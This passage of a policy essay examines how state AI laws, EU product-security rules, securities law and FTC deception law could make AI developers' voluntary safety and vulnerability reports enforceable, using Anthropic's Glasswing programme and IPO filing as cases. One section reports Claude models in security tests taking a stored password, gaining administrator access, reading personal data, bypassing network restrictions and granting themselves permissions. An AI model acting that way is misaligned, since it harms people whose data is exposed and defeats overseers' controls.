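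The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. If a developer saw a 10% chance (an invented figure) of being caught and fined the full amount for a false statement, the expected fine would be $100,000, much less than a large sales contract is worth. The EU can fine a company with worldwide turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. In both places, reputational damage may deter a company more than the fine, particularly if it sells security.

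In California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and New York's Act creates no right for private people to sue. A researcher who finds a false statement can publish the evidence or send it to the authorities, but can't sue the company under these provisions.

#### People who can check from inside

Some employees are better placed than researchers to notice a false report. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the authorities. Its law also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the employee who reports. Davis Wright Tremaine wrongly presents the channel as something Illinois adds to California's approach. The firm notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower protection.

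These protections wouldn't cover a partner's engineer who knew that Anthropic had overstated the programme's results. They also might not cover an Anthropic employee who handled vulnerability reports but had no responsibility for critical incidents.

Illinois's auditor will have a more regular role. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer can pay for the audit if the fee doesn't depend on the result. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the method. This is stronger than a review that the developer can decline to repeat. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, so a clean audit will not mean that a restricted programme worked.

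### The first statutory documents

A developer might not publish a separate "SB 53 report" for each model, because a system card can satisfy the law. The developer can add the required items to a card it would probably have published anyway. The compulsory part can be very short. It covers basic facts such as the release date and supported languages, the intended uses and restrictions, and summaries of the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Most of a detailed system card is therefore voluntary, even when the card fulfils a legal duty.

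Anthropic has gone further in separating its legal duties from its voluntary policy, with a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the compliance framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal use of models. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed.

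Both positions comply with SB 53, which requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use but does not require a promise to stop in any particular situation. The law also penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, so a precise commitment creates a legal risk that vaguer wording avoids. A company that wants to keep ambitious safety goals therefore has a reason to put them in a different document.

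This could make the statutory framework less informative than the voluntary one. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of how they "approach" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amended law is more closely aligned with California's, and the two lists of topics are nearly the same. The words "in detail" may still give New York's regulator better grounds to object to a vague description.

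It is also uncertain whether having a separate document for SB 53 puts the Responsible Scaling Policy beyond the law's reach. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the policy seems to fit that description. If a court agreed, Anthropic could face a penalty for breaking the policy, including the kind of missed risk discussion that a forum post alleged after the Mythos launch. Anthropic could answer that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is. Anthropic's reading seems somewhat more natural, but the law's text doesn't settle the question.

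Readers should therefore check which document contains a commitment. Anthropic could be fined for breaking a promise in its compliance framework, but may not be if the same promise appears only in its scaling policy. It might also be free to change the scaling policy without publishing a justification, which California requires within 30 days of a material change to the framework.

A limited search found no study that scored developers' SB 53 filings item by item, so it is hard to say how typical Anthropic is. On the evidence so far, outsiders do not seem to learn more about restricted programmes from the statutory documents than from voluntary ones. The laws do give regulators more to work with and make it riskier for a developer to publish nothing about a new model.

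SB 53's disclosure duties may not last, because the law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A new federal law could strengthen those duties or remove them. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, according to thezvi, who did not think the draft was clearly better than passing no bill.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable.

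The accord calls for an outside auditor, so on paper it goes further than the California and New York laws, which do not require one. The Illinois law is the closest comparison, but it also sets rules on the auditor's independence and access to documents, requires the company to publish a redacted report, and provides a penalty if there is no audit. The accord has no comparable penalty. If only the company and its board could read the audit, the public would learn little more than that it had taken place.

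The accord's reported terms do not include figures on vulnerabilities, access or misuse, so they would not fill the gaps in a programme report. Although the accord is voluntary, a company that falsely claimed its auditor had approved its controls on catastrophic risk might break the rule on misleading statements in California's SB 53.

The accord is separate from an earlier voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, set up under an executive order of 2 June. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump to publish that framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. A secret review can still protect the public if officials find a dangerous flaw and make the developer fix it, but readers can't tell whether a developer followed rules they aren't allowed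 to see.

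## How voluntary reports compare with product-security and investor rules

Some older and broader laws also cover parts of a programme report. The European Union regulates the security of software products, US securities law governs what a company tells investors, and consumer-protection law applies to misleading statements to customers, including voluntary ones.

### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

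The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the Union. Most of them start on 11 December 2027, but one reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must notify ENISA and a national computer-security incident response team through a shared online platform. This duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission.

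In this invented example, a router maker that uses wolfSSL learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 2 November that attackers are using the forged-certificate flaw against its routers. It releases a fix on 16 November.

| Step | Deadline | In the example | What the maker reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the attacks | 9 a.m., 3 November | That attackers are exploiting the flaw, and which EU countries have the product |
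| Notification | 72 hours after learning of them | 9 a.m., 5 November | The product, the general nature of the flaw and attack, and what the maker and users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | 30 November | Severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

As far as is publicly known, the real wolfSSL flaw has not triggered the duty, which depends on exploitation rather than severity. The flaw is rated critical, but CISA had recorded no exploitation of it by late April. The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed would not trigger the duty either, unless attackers exploited one. The two flaws that VulnCheck knew attackers had used are the most likely to qualify, if the products are on the EU market and their makers learned of the attacks after the duty began.

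The duty falls on the manufacturer, not on the AI developer whose model found the flaw. Anthropic must report only exploited flaws in products it supplies itself, such as Claude Code, though it may voluntarily report a flaw in someone else's router. A bank that repairs software it uses only internally does not have to report, because it does not put that software on the market. Volunteers who give code away outside any business are also exempt, while foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. Many of the maintainers who receive Anthropic's findings will therefore never have to file a notification.

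Little of this reaches the public directly. The manufacturer must tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves, and the authorities can warn them if it does not. The notifications are confidential. They also need not include who discovered the flaw or with which model, so even someone who could read them all could not tell from them how much Glasswing had achieved.

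The rules that start in December 2027 should help readers more. Once an update is available, manufacturers will have to publish a description and the severity of each vulnerability it fixes, though they may delay publication to give users time to install the update. They will also have to tell the maintainer when they find a flaw in an open-source component. Many fixes to Glasswing partners' commercial products would then be publicly recorded, which often does not happen now. Readers would still not know how many flaws had been found but not fixed. The Act's fines for breaking the reporting duty, up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, also apply only from December 2027.

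### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. Anthropic filed its statement publicly on 26 October 2026 and listed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, so the SEC's review cannot be taken as a check on the facts.

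The filing mentions Glasswing. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), it says Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview through the programme and initially restricted access to selected organisations because of what the model could do. Press coverage of the filing has not reported any patch totals, survey results or mention of the 90-day promise, though the 335-page document may contain some.

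Investor law would not normally require those figures. A company must disclose material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter. The $100 million in usage credits promised to Glasswing participants is 0.6% of that. Whether the patch rate is 12% or 60% matters a great deal to software users but would barely change the company's value.

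The reported passages on safeguards in Anthropic's IPO filing are general. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) describes guardrails and trusted-access programmes designed to block misuse, but gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the filing's warning that dangerous abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". This admission is useful, but it doesn't help readers judge how careful a developer is, because a careless one could make it too.

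Risk factors take up 93 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is weak evidence of candour, because listing a risk protects a company if investors later sue. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

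#### The same events in Anthropic's public posts

Anthropic's IPO filing gives a fairly detailed account of the four Claude models that entered outside systems during security tests. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In one session, an early version of a model was given an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access and read someone's personal data. The article says Anthropic had not previously disclosed the incidents, but the company had announced three in July and the fourth in September.

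Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* (2026), an Argentine account that gives page numbers, reports that the filing attributes the cause to a configuration error in tests designed by an outside partner and says Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated or tried to evade oversight. Neither newspaper mentions the biased reasoning and recklessness that Anthropic had acknowledged in September. If the prospectus also omits them, its explanation is closer to the one from July, which the company had already withdrawn. The filing does not present the models as blameless, though, because Diario Popular reports that Anthropic says elsewhere in it that its models and others have got around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they were not supposed to have.

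Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect it against theft. On 30 November, after the listing, Amodei wrote publicly that the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and was also meant to improve the model's alignment. The blogger at techtrenches.dev complains that Anthropic presented the same fact as a business risk before the listing and as safety leadership afterwards. He says nobody outside the company can check either date, but he believes a delay took place because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

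That inference is reasonable, and it is stronger because Anthropic also told investors, who may dislike a delay that the company's critics would welcome. Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos is weaker. He made it in a reply to a safety advocate, which thezvi reprinted, and such a reader would want to hear it. He also said in the reply that "many companies secured their cyber infrastructure" before similar models spread, but he gave no number.

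In one case the investor document was more up to date than the safety documents. Rijo reported that Anthropic filed an amendment on 2 November adding that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR's study of the acceleration, published three days later, found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated it. Some of the difference may reflect events since August, but a company selling shares has a strong reason to correct its account before the sale.

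In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks Anthropic tried to look like a normal company by playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. Many newspapers, however, found the filing alarming. Both reactions are understandable, since a prospectus can list a catastrophe as a risk without indicating how likely it is.

#### Liability for a false prospectus

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, though a deliberate falsehood can also be a crime. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

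Damages under Section 11 can be far larger than fines under the AI statutes. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the discovery of a false statement pushed the shares 1% below that price, the total loss would be about $813 million, while the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. But Section 11 damages only cover losses below the offering price. The shares opened at $111.50, so a false statement could cut their value by a quarter before investors had a claim under this section.

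Ordinary blog posts are subject to a different rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans deception in connection with buying or selling shares. Investors who sue under it must show that a false statement was material and that the company made it knowingly or recklessly. An inflated patch count might not be material, but a false claim that nobody had misused Mythos would more likely be, because serious misuse could lead to lawsuits and new restrictions.

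### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not need to prove intent, and it can act even if the company could lawfully have said nothing.

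In 2000 the failing online toy shop Toysmart offered its customer list for sale, although its privacy policy said it would never share customers' information with third parties. The FTC sued Toysmart for deception, holding it to a promise it had written itself. A settlement limited who could buy the list, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have it destroyed.

The FTC has also applied this law to accuracy figures for AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests had found the detector 53% accurate on general text. A developer that used a true-positive rate to sell a scanning service could face a similar complaint if the rate did not hold for the code its customers scan.

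The FTC would have a weak case over Glasswing's 90-day promise, because Anthropic published an update in May that arguably kept it, and the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. It would have a little evidence of that, since flyingpenguin told readers to postpone purchases until the report was due. Anthropic's promise never to remove a hash from its ledger would be easier to enforce, because a missing hash would plainly break it. Amodei's promise on the day of the listing, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems are safe, would be much harder to enforce, because Anthropic decides when it is confident.

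The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices distinguishes firm, verifiable commitments from aspirational ones. Under the directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it claims to follow, but only if the commitment it broke was firm and verifiable. The directive would not directly cover the Glasswing promise, which was not part of such a code, but the test is useful for any promise. The Glasswing deadline, "within 90 days", is firm and verifiable, but the promised content, "what we've learned", probably is not.

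The FTC's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order that makes later violations expensive. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

Little is known about the FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI developers. Reuters reported on 30 September, in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. Axios reported, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The FTC has not announced any findings, and an inquiry is not evidence that a company deceived anyone.

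### Which law would improve which part of a report

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Investor law | Deception law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 24 hours, but only for exploited flaws | Before the share sale, then in regular filings | Can hold a company to a date it chose |
| Completeness | Every exploited flaw a manufacturer knows of; published fixes from December 2027 | Facts that matter to investors | Facts whose omission makes a statement misleading |
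| Truthfulness | Regulators can question the manufacturer | Investors can sue over a false prospectus without proving intent | The FTC can act without proving intent |
| Public access | Notices to users; notifications stay confidential | Anyone can read the filing | Adds nothing unless the company publishes |

The EU's law would do most for speed and, from December 2027, for the completeness of records on fixes. Investor law would do most for truthfulness, and it makes public a document that the company has strong reasons to check. But none of these laws would have forced Anthropic to publish its partners' total number of fixes by 6 July, so a legislator who wanted that figure would have to require it explicitly.

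### The case against making the reports compulsory

The main objection to legal liability is that it makes companies write less, and more vaguely. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claims about blog posts and press releases from SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, because the statements were too general for investors to rely on. He allowed a claim to proceed over a detailed security statement on the company's website, which described practices that the SEC said the company had not followed. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025, but a cautious company would still conclude that specific statements create more legal risk than vague ones.

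Nike responded to such a risk by publishing less. An activist sued the company under California's consumer law over its statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, and in 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that the law could apply to those statements. Nike then did not release its next corporate responsibility report publicly. It settled the case for $1.5 million in 2003 and resumed publication in 2005, with a list of its factories.

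Broader evidence on how liability affects disclosure is mixed. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 lawsuits over companies' disclosures and found that the companies provided less information afterwards. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, Skinner (1994) found that companies warned investors ahead of about 25% of very disappointing results, compared with less than 10% of other results. He argued that fear of lawsuits was one reason. Liability may therefore lead companies to disclose serious bad news sooner but omit the optional details that make a programme report useful.

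Anthropic's own documents give mixed evidence. Anthropic (2026) published its first notice of the share offering on 1 June, under a rule that limits what such notices can contain, and the notice included almost no information. The prospectus described the training delay less precisely than Amodei's later essay did, but it gave exact lengths for the test sessions that went wrong. Preparing for the listing is at best a weak explanation for why the Glasswing figures did not change between May and late August, because Anthropic published a long risk report and an account of its models' break-ins that summer.

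A legal duty could also lock in poor measures. If a law written in April 2026 had required developers to report "vulnerabilities found", they would have had to publish the least informative number in every report, and might have published nothing else. A duty that applied only to restricted programmes would give developers a reason to avoid them, by keeping a model internal or releasing it widely sooner.

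On the other hand, a duty would make openness less of a disadvantage, because OpenAI and Google would have to publish the same figures as Anthropic. The objections are weakest against a narrow duty. A law could require a few counts with fixed definitions, such as flaws reported, flaws patched and organisations with access, and protect developers who promptly correct honest mistakes. Those counts would be hard to make vague. Explanations, early findings and accounts of what went wrong could stay voluntary, because lawyers would be most likely to cut them from a mandatory report.
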